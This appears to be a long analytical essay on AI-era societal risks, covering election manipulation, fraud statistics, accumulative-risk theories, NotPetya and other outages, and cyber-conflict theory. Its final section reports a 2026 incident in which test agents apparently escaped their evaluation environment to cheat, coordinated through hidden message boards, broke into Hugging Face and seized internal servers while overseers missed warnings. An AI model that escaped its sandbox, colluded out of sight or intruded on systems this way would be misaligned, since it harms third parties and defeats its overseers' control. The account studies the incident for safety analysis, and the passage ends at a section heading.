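Suspected online manipulation has had its largest political consequence in Romania. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

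Two days earlier, the president had declassified intelligence reports. They alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, that people who promoted Georgescu were paid about $381,000 in total, and that there were more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The reports compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere and said that Russia was targeting Romania. The court found that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had distorted the contest.

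The public evidence established much less than that. TikTok said it had removed networks of fake accounts, including some that promoted Georgescu, and his claim to have spent nothing was hard to reconcile with the paid promotion. The declassified reports did not prove that Russia had directed the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, to one of the influencer campaigns that helped him. The declassified reports mostly described paid influencers and coordinated accounts, and contained little about AI.

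Nobody showed how many votes the campaign had moved, either. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the campaign would probably have needed to win him hundreds of thousands of votes to put him in the runoff. It may have done so, given how fast he rose, but he also appealed to voters who were angry with the established parties. The authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, where George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Support on that scale is hard to attribute to TikTok accounts alone, although anger at the annulment may have led some voters to back Simion.

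The annulment was still a large-scale outcome, and the court ordered it without an estimate of how many voters had changed their minds. An adversary might therefore be able to disrupt an election without persuading a majority, by leaving convincing signs of interference and letting the country's own institutions react. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. A high standard of proof makes this kind of disruption harder, but it also makes a manipulated result more likely to stand.

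### Elections in 2026

The evidence from 2026 so far is mostly about how AI is used in elections, with less on whether it changes the results. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. One of their sources is a case study by Convos, an AI company, of that year's Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The case study is the company's account of its own campaign work, not an independent test. Campaigns that adopt a new tool also tend to change other things at the same time, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

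The American midterm elections on November 3, 2026 could provide better evidence if campaigns choose at random which voters an AI contacts. Voter records show who voted, so researchers could measure the effect on turnout directly. Ballots are secret, so to measure vote switching without surveys, a campaign would have to assign whole precincts at random and compare their results. It would need a great many precincts to detect an effect of a fraction of a percentage point.

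## Fraud and the adding-up of small harms

Fraudsters have an easier task than election campaigns, because each deception pays off by itself. Online fraud is probably the clearest example of repetition on a very large scale.

### How much fraudsters take

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, almost 3,000 a day (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, and fraud accounted for almost 85% of them. Fake investments alone cost victims $8.6 billion. The total is about twenty times the property-loss threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, though it comes from a huge number of separate crimes rather than a single incident.

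Losses were about five times as high as in 2020, but the number of complaints had grown by only 27%, so the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own reports, similarly attributed the growth in losses largely to more people losing $100,000 or more, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Losses seem to have grown mainly because fraudsters took more from each victim.

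Losses don't rise everywhere. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted A$3.1 billion of reported losses in 2022 and about A$2.0 billion in 2024.

These are only the reported losses, and the FTC says victims never report the vast majority of frauds. It estimates that the full cost in the United States may have been as high as $195.9 billion in 2024, but the range of uncertainty is wide. People aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion of losses to the FTC that year, and its estimates of their true losses run from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

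The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is 7.1 times the FBI's total, and the group's figure for crimes involving cryptocurrency is also 7.1 times the FBI's. The group seems to have multiplied every FBI number by the same factor. If so, its estimate can't show whether unreported fraud is growing faster or slower than reported fraud.

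The American economy produced about $30 trillion in 2025. Excluding the nearly $1.6 billion reported by complainants abroad, reported losses were about 0.06% of that. The Consumer Federation's estimate would be about 0.5%, and the FTC's highest estimate for 2024 about 0.7% of that year's output. Even the highest figure is smaller than the economy's growth in an ordinary year. Fraud also transfers money without destroying the factories and skills that produced it, although much of the money leaves the country.

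A society can lose perhaps $150 billion a year to fraud and keep working, but individual victims can suffer severely. More than 12,000 people aged 60 or over told the FBI they had lost over $100,000 each. In one programme, the FBI warns people who are being scammed, and it referred 38 of those people to specialists for suicide intervention.

### Scam centres and AI

Fake cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.2 billion of the reported losses. The fraudster typically makes contact through a text message or dating app, moves the conversation to a private messaging service, and introduces a fake trading platform. The victim sees invented profits and invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudster demands taxes and fees, then disappears.

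This takes a lot of conversation, so it requires many workers. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to work in scam operations.

AI could replace much of this labour, and fraud might even give AI agents their own income. The FBI says scammers already use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. But AI's measured contribution is still small. In 2025, the first year for which the FBI published such a count, 22,364 complaints contained AI-related information, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for 71% of these AI-related losses.

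The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell they were talking to a machine. The count also doesn't show that the scams it includes succeeded because of AI. People who mentioned AI in complaints about investment fraud lost $145,000 on average, compared with $118,500 for investment fraud generally. AI may have made those scams more effective, or the more elaborate gangs may have been the first to use it. The Consumer Federation's larger figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is again about seven times the FBI's and doesn't appear to be a separate measurement.

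The timing gives some reason to doubt how much AI has contributed so far. Reported losses rose by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. AI may have kept the growth going, but it hasn't visibly sped it up.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that harms which look tolerable one at a time can eventually destroy a civilisation. She distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An *accumulative* risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.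 She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

Her main example takes place in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust the information they would need to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

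Fraud contributes to two of the conditions in this story, insecurity and distrust. Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could start the collapse once society had become fragile enough, but the trigger in the example, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The example therefore doesn't show that the collapse depended on years of erosion.

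She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid is at least as good an example in support of the objection. It hit almost every country at once, and institutions survived, partly because the same connections let countries share vaccines and research.

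### What the harms wear down

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more detailed account of the erosion. He assumes a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agents have unlimited ambitions. His argument has three steps.

The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. Some come from misuse, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and help with biological weapons. Others are accidents, or side effects like unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

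In the second step, these harms interact and together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales thinks this could happen because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and leave the state less able to act. A series of emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in Britain's hospitals. Rich people hold much of the power to respond, but they can buy protection from many of the harms and so may see little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

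The third step is catastrophe, which Bales thinks could happen in three ways. A few people or states might gain extreme and lasting power. Competition might lead institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests. Or AI systems might take over a society too weak and divided to stop them. The last possibility bears directly on Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, because such a society would be much worse at correcting its mistakes. Bales mentions only in a footnote that an outside disaster, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, might finish off a weakened society, so the idea of a sudden trigger comes mostly from Kasirzadeh.

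Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on how things could go badly and sets aside most of the ways AI could help defenders. He also concedes that one harm can reduce others, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents them. His description of the danger is reasonable, but he says almost nothing about how likely it is.

### How a moderate shock could be enough

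Whether small harms add up to a catastrophe depends largely on whether they damage society's ability to repair itself. A toy model, which is neither Kasirzadeh's nor Bales's, shows why. Let D be the damage to that ability, from 0 (none) to 100 (no ability left), and suppose that new harms add a fixed number of points to D each year.

If institutions always repair a fifth of the damage each year, harms of 2 points a year lead to steady damage of 10, and harms of 4 points to steady damage of 20. After a shock, damage returns to the same level. That is a stable cost. But if damage also weakens the institutions that make the repairs, the amount they repair in a year might be

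0.2 × D × (1 − D/100).

| New harm each year | Damage settles at | Sudden shock that causes collapse | Time to recover halfway from a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | more than 77 | 4 years |
| 4 | 28 | more than 45 | 7 years |
| 4.8 | 40 | more than 20 | 17 years |
| More than 5 | Never settles | No shock needed | – |

Raising the yearly harm by a fifth, from 4 points to 4.8, more than halves the largest shock society can survive. A disaster it would once have got through easily can now start a self-reinforcing decline. Somebody watching only the level of damage would have seen it rise from 28 to 40 and might have thought society could still absorb much more.

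The model's numbers are invented, and no real society has a single measure of damage. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how anyone would recognise that one was near. In the model, recovery from small shocks slows well before the collapse, so slower recovery is one possible warning sign.

### Is fraud wearing institutions down?

Rising losses don't show whether the cost of fraud will stabilize, because a cost that eventually levels off also rises first. Growth of 26% a year rarely lasts long, but if the Consumer Federation's estimate kept growing at that rate and the economy grew by 5% a year, fraud would reach 5% of national output in about 13 years, which would be hard to call stable. A better test is whether the response to fraud is getting weaker.

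When victims report fraud quickly, a specialist FBI team asks banks to freeze the stolen money before the criminals can move it on. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The decline in this rate is a little worrying, since the bureau's earlier reports gave 73% for 2022, 71% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. The team froze more money in 2025 than in any of those years, so it hasn't become less capable in absolute terms, but the criminals' methods may be improving faster. The FBI says that in some account takeovers they make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at the same time. The amount frozen in 2025 was also small compared with losses of more than $20 billion.

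Defenders also use what they learn in one case to stop others. In March 2025, the team froze a bank account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly person in Missouri who was trying to buy a property. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

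Rules about who pays for fraud can change the incentives of the companies that handle the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to prevent fraud. The rule doesn't cover international payments or cryptocurrency, so criminals can switch to those. In Australia, losses fell after the government set up its anti-scam centre in 2023 and banks and telecoms companies tightened their controls, though it's hard to prove how much each measure contributed. The fall shows that losses can come down even while criminals' technology improves.

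The evidence on trust is weaker. Reported losses to criminals impersonating government officials nearly doubled in 2025, to $798 million. Some criminals pose as firms, or as the FBI's complaint centre, and claim they can recover money a victim has already lost. Victims of these scams have good reason to be suspicious of the next genuine official who calls. But in the Pew Research Center's surveys, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government in the early 1960s, and no more than about 30% have since 2007. Most of that decline came long before online fraud became common, so fraud can't explain it.

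The strongest argument that fraud damages institutions comes from the countries where the gangs operate. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that scam syndicates in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar took in about $43.8 billion a year, equal to nearly 40% of the three countries' combined formal economies. The estimate is rough, but criminals with that much money can bribe police officers and politicians. Fraud may be seriously weakening these much smaller states, even though it is a stable cost in the United States.

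### Losing influence without an adversary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of accumulating harm to a case without criminals, collapse or hostile AI. It argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people can't get it back. These systems have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on people may lose out to those that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters whose labour it no longer needs.

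*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version of this, in which widespread AI use pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Bales adds that AI systems may pursue easily measured targets such as economic output at the expense of human wellbeing. Output could keep growing throughout, so the comparison with national income that makes fraud look manageable would not reveal the danger.

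*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group, identifies an assumption behind such accounts, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, because blackouts, market crashes and wars would also disrupt the chip factories and data centres that AI needs, which might slow some of the harms before they became irreversible. Gradual disempowerment doesn't have this problem, because it can happen without such disruptions.

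The argument's weakness is that people would have to let the harms add up for a long time while they still had votes, money and legal authority. They could tax AI profits, share ownership more widely, or require human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues answer that prevention would take international coordination and major changes to society, because a country that held back alone could fall behind. That makes failure plausible but doesn't show it is likely. Fraud victims know something has gone wrong once the money is gone, and their complaints give banks and governments a reason to act, whereas someone who lets an AI system make a decision because it does so better or more cheaply has nothing to report.

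## NotPetya and the spread of a cyberattack

On June 27, 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya wiped computers at companies around the world within hours. The attackers broke into one small Ukrainian software firm, and from there the program spread by itself, so they didn't have to deceive each victim separately, as fraudsters do.

### From one supplier to companies around the world

The firm made M.E.Doc, accounting software that most Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The attackers took over its update servers and hid their own program in the updates. Customers' computers accepted the program because it came from a trusted supplier. Because M.E.Doc was a critical node, one break-in gave the attackers access to thousands of organisations.

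Inside a network, NotPetya spread between machines in two main ways. It exploited a Windows flaw on computers that didn't have Microsoft's March fix. It also collected passwords left in a computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines, which put even updated computers at risk, according to Smarter MSP, an IT vendor's blog. The program then scrambled each disk and demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the data.

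The shipping company Maersk was vulnerable because a finance executive in Odesa had asked for the accounting software M.E.Doc to be installed on a single computer, according to Andy Greenberg's WIRED article, reposted by ISSP as *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). NotPetya spread through the connections between offices rather than by searching the whole internet for new victims. A company with one branch in Ukraine could therefore lose its computers in Denmark and New Jersey, while most companies without such a link escaped.

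Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and noted that the program had infected Russian computers too. That is a weak defence, because a program that spreads by itself can easily reach its makers' own country. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

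### What it cost and how the victims recovered

The usual estimate of the damage, $10 billion worldwide, comes from a White House assessment that a former homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, confirmed to Greenberg. No detailed calculation came with it. Tech2Geek, a minor technology site, lists losses of $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx and its subsidiary TNT, $384 million for the building-materials firm Saint-Gobain and $188 million for the food company Mondelez. With up to $300 million for Maersk, the five companies' losses add up to about $2.1 billion. If the $10 billion total is right, other victims bore nearly four-fifths of it. The figure for a single company also depends on what it counts. Merck, for example, later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

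Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. In the meantime, its staff did their usual work by hand, and the chairman said volumes fell by only about 20%. Merck took longer to recover and had to borrow doses of one of its own vaccines from a US government stockpile.

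Maersk was also very lucky. It had about 150 domain controllers, servers that record who may use the network, and each kept a copy of the others' data. All of them were on the same network, and NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Staff flew its data to England and used it to rebuild. The copies protected Maersk against servers failing separately but offered almost no protection against a vulnerability they all shared.

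Ukraine suffered most. Greenberg reports that the attack hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports and more than 22 banks, and that one official estimated it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. Yet the power stayed on, and the economy grew by about 2.5% that year. NotPetya destroyed data on office computers but left power lines, factories and most computer hardware intact. Many organisations could work on paper for a while, and staff at Chernobyl measured radiation by hand. A week after the attack, police seized M.E.Doc's servers, which closed the attackers' original way in.

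These protections would not always be enough. A bank can't process millions of card payments on paper, and people who have never worked without computers may not know how to. The NotPetya attackers also didn't attack the organisations again while they were rebuilding.

### A mistake that reached further, and an attack on one company

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update. Its software supplied 20 values to a component that expected 21, and when the component tried to read the 21st, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

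Many of the machines couldn't download the correction because they couldn't start, so somebody had to repair them one by one. At ten minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take one person about 700 working years. But thousands of organisations had their own technicians working at once, and CrowdStrike said 97% of its customers' Windows systems were back within six days. The repair was also simple, since the data was still there and the technicians only had to delete one file.

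The attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in August 2025 had a much narrower target. JLR stopped production for five weeks from September 1. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. BusinessCloud reports that most of this was lost manufacturing output. Suppliers could be harmed without being hacked, because their main customer had stopped buying parts.

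| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attack through a supplier | Supplier's mistake | Attack on one company |
| How the harm spread | By itself, through connected networks | One update sent to many customers | Lost orders and deliveries |
| Estimated cost | $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion for large US companies | £1.9 billion in Britain |
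| Recovery | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's systems | Most machines within a week | Five weeks before production restarted |

The costs aren't directly comparable. The CrowdStrike figure, from the insurance-data company Parametrix, covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The JLR figure is a modelled estimate with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and, according to ITPro, excludes any ransom.

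JLR's losses were large enough to appear in national statistics. Output at British vehicle makers fell by almost 29% that September, which took about 0.17 percentage points off the month's GDP. The £1.9 billion total is about 0.06% of Britain's annual GDP, roughly the same share as reported online fraud losses in the United States. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, which suggests that ministers feared some suppliers would go bankrupt before production recovered.

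CrowdStrike was both a critical node and the source of a shared vulnerability, because the same software ran with deep access on all the machines that crashed. JLR was a critical node without a shared flaw, so technical variety among its suppliers did not protect them. They needed other customers or enough cash to survive without JLR's orders.

An attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's updates might have wiped the 8.5 million machines that its faulty update crashed in 2024, causing damage like NotPetya's on the scale of that accident. This is a good reason to worry about suppliers with so much access. But the accident shows only how far a bad update can spread, and an attacker would first have had to break into a security company and remain undetected.

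### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, thinks cyberattacks usually disappoint the governments that order them. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Speed is how quickly an operation produces results, intensity is how much effect it has, and control is the attacker's ability to determine what happens.

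Hackers face this trade-off because they have to secretly use systems that other people designed and run. Learning how such a system works takes time, so a hurried attack tends to have less effect than they hoped, or effects they didn't intend. A more damaging attack usually requires deeper access, which gives defenders more chances to discover it.

Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russia's operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers who had spent at least six months inside power companies' networks cut electricity to about 230,000 people, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. A year later, a more sophisticated attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Both attacks were controlled but slow. NotPetya did far more damage, but the attackers lost control of where it spread. The damage to Maersk did not improve Russia's position in Ukraine, and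 it contributed to American sanctions.

In a 2020 spying operation, Russian hackers hid code in an update from SolarWinds, another software supplier, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Unlike the NotPetya attackers, they went deeper into only a hundred or so of their victims, and they stole information without wiping anything. They kept control of their access by doing little visible harm.

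Jason Healey (2022), an American specialist in cyber conflict, disputes the claim that cyber operations have limited usefulness, objecting in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that it leaves out several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trade-off applies wherever an operation relies on secret exploitation, and that such operations become less effective as their goals become more important and urgent.

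The theory explains well why a government can't easily use hacking to force another to change its policy. It is less reassuring about an adversary that wants to do as much damage as possible. Such an adversary doesn't need to control who suffers, so it can give up that control for speed and intensity, as NotPetya's makers did in practice. It still needs enough control to avoid early discovery and to keep the program from disabling the machines it depends on to spread.

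### What past losses can show

The historical record also supports the sceptics. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, has compared the costliest cyber events since the late 1990s with natural disasters. He argues that the natural disasters remain worse, largely because people can reverse most digital damage. A company can reinstall a wiped computer in an hour, but rebuilding a flooded house takes months. Hurricane Katrina cost about sixteen times as much as NotPetya.

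The worst losses appear to be growing. The International Monetary Fund reported in April 2024 that extreme losses to companies from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That is still a small sum for most countries, though it could bankrupt a company.

The record of cyberattacks has the same limitation as the data on terrorism. A few decades without a $500 billion cyberattack show that such attacks are not common, but not whether they are impossible or happen about once a century. Skilled hackers were also scarce during those decades, and most of them wanted money or secrets. Criminals who relied on extortion had little reason to permanently destroy a country's banking system, because they would have had nobody left to extort.

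### Could AI loosen the trade-off?

AI could weaken the trilemma if it comes mainly from the time skilled people need to understand an unfamiliar system. A government with a few dozen experts who can study a power company's network might be able to use thousands of AI agents to do the same work, each on a different company. AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026. An agent inside a network could also examine each machine before acting, whereas NotPetya followed fixed rules. This might let an attacker achieve speed and intensity while keeping more control.

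This is plausible for the technical part of the work, but nobody has shown it in an attack on a whole country. Some of what an attacker needs to know isn't on the network. An agent may learn which server handles a hospital's records without knowing whether the nurses can manage on paper. It may also have no safe way to test an attack on equipment that exists in only one place. More activity also gives defenders more to notice, unless each agent becomes much harder to detect.

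Defenders can use the same tools and have the advantage of being allowed to inspect their own systems openly. Whether AI narrows the gap therefore depends partly on whether they can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that experts doubt the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI agents could soon take over the entire internet. But it adds that disrupting a few widely used providers could affect banking, aviation and business communications.

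Dependence on such providers seems to be growing. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the market for cloud infrastructure (rented computing and storage) in 2025, up from roughly half in 2018. Large providers can afford better security than most of their customers, so this concentration probably makes ordinary break-ins rarer. It also means that a provider's failure disrupts more organisations at once.

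### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within a few days in November 2026. Microsoft's email and workplace services went down on November 12. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped nearly all departing flights for about five hours. On November 16, a software bug slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank.

Microsoft's outage was a cascading failure. Its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services, had contained a defect since July. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, about 14% of capacity was already unavailable for another reason when a routine switchover sent more traffic through the affected servers. As some stopped responding, their traffic moved to the rest and overloaded those too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Spare servers normally protect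 a service, but here moving traffic to them spread the failure. The outage lasted almost 24 hours according to Microsoft's own times, as reported in STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026), though some reports said 36.

The aviation failure began during routine work on a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable. The trouble affected 17 of the agency's 22 regional control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Technicians stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and a second site in Texas.

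L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper cable to fibre. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the equipment's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says its device worked as configured. Each company has an interest in blaming the other, but neither claims that anybody attacked the network. The FAA calls the cause "a technical problem" in its *Nationwide Ground Stop* notice.

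The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. But some radar and radio kept working, and controllers and pilots safely landed the nearly 3,500 aircraft in the air, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the economic cost in the billions. He was also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system, which is a reason to treat his estimate with some caution.

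Secretary of State Marco Rubio said intelligence agencies had found "zero evidence" linking the failures to hostile actors, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. The public explanations support this, since they describe separate faults in different systems. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says rumours of an attack still led people in the United States and Britain to panic-buy generators and emergency supplies. An adversary could therefore cause some disruption just by claiming responsibility for an accident.

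These failures are good evidence that faults at a few nodes can interrupt essential services across a country, but weaker evidence about how long an attacker could keep those services down. Nobody was working against the technicians when they blocked the faulty router, whereas a competent attacker might have waited for them to restore the network and then struck from another site.

### Millions of servers with the same flaw

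The Guardian's experts also blamed the pace of software repairs, because AI now finds flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. This explanation doesn't fit the two largest outages well, though it fits PHP better. Microsoft's defect had existed for months before ordinary traffic exposed it, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old cables.

PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own commands on a server. The flaws exposed more than 50 million servers, and over half remained unpatched on November 19, according to the security company Censys, cited in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

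That day, the developers fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the repairs was needed because an earlier fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. The security firm Depthfirst had used AI models to find one of the critical flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*. The newly disclosed flaws affect all supported versions of PHP, but an attacker can use them only on servers with unusual settings. Attackers could therefore compromise far fewer servers at once through these flaws than the total number running PHP.

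PHP2Shell was the more dangerous case, and attackers did use it. They installed backdoors in some systems and sometimes deployed destructive tools. Suspected China-linked hackers breached a network affiliated with the US government. By late November, nobody had reported a program that used the flaw to spread by itself and wipe servers on NotPetya's scale. Attackers who want to steal secrets have good reason not to release such a program, because it would alert every administrator who still hadn't installed the fix. An attacker who only wanted destruction would not have that reason to hold back, and could still have targeted more than 25 million servers weeks after the fix came out.

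## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents left the test environment to look for ways to cheat. They did little damage, but the break-in is better evidence than most laboratory tests of what a large group of agents can do to a real company with defenders.

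### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden code known as a flag. From July 7, OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents on such tasks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the agents' full ability. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

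In this test, though, each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They got in with login details that people had left exposed online and through flaws in Hugging Face's software.

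According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and that the software it publishes was clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, which seem to be connected to the tests. OpenAI says its own customers' data and its products were unaffected.

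| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards and reach the internet |
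| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

### Detection that didn't stop the agents

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice a problem, and another day to connect it to Hugging Face. But its staff had seen earlier versions of the same behaviour at least three times. In June, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In July, OpenAI shut down the affected service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise at the time how significant the agents'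 communication was.

A campaign can therefore continue after people detect it if they don't understand what they are seeing or have no reason to stop it. Any estimate based only on the chance of an alarm will overstate how safe an organisation is.

Hugging Face responded faster, cutting the agents off about two days after they got in. AI that sorts through security alerts had helped it notice the intrusion. It then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually have taken days.

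The agents remained active inside OpenAI after they lost access to Hugging Face. By July 19 they had gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and unusual activity there finally set off the alarm.

### What the agents wanted

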